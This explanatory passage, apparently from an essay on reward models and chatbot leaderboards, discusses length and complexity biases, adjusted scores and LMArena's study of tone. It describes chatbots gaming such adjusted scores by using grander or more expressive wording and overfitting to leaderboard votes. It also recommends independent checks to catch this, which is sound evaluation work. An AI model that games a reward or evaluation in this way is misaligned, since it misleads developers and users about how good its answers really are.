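Using double rewriting, Reber and colleagues found a possible case of this in a real reward model. Its developers had tried to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. That preference had shrunk less than simple averages suggested, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. The researchers studied only the reward models, so they can't say whether a chatbot trained on the new one would write simpler answers. That possibility is worrying for conceptual questions, because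 adding a distinction or an objection usually makes an answer more complex.

Developers can also turn to features that the adjustment ignores. Once extra length no longer raises the score, a chatbot can still replace a plain sentence with a grander one of the same length. LMArena studied tone because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Nobody has shown that the earlier control for length and markdown caused this change, but such a change would be expected if an expressive tone still wins votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns more generally that unequal access to Arena's data lets some developers overfit to its votes, so their models improve more there than elsewhere.

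A developer who trains on an adjusted score should therefore check the result with a method not used in the training. For example, experts could score neutral versions of the chatbot's answers from before and after training. If the adjusted score has risen but the experts' scores haven't, the chatbot has probably learned a style that the adjustment missed. The developer should also repeat the randomised edits on the new answers, because a weight estimated from the old ones may no longer apply.
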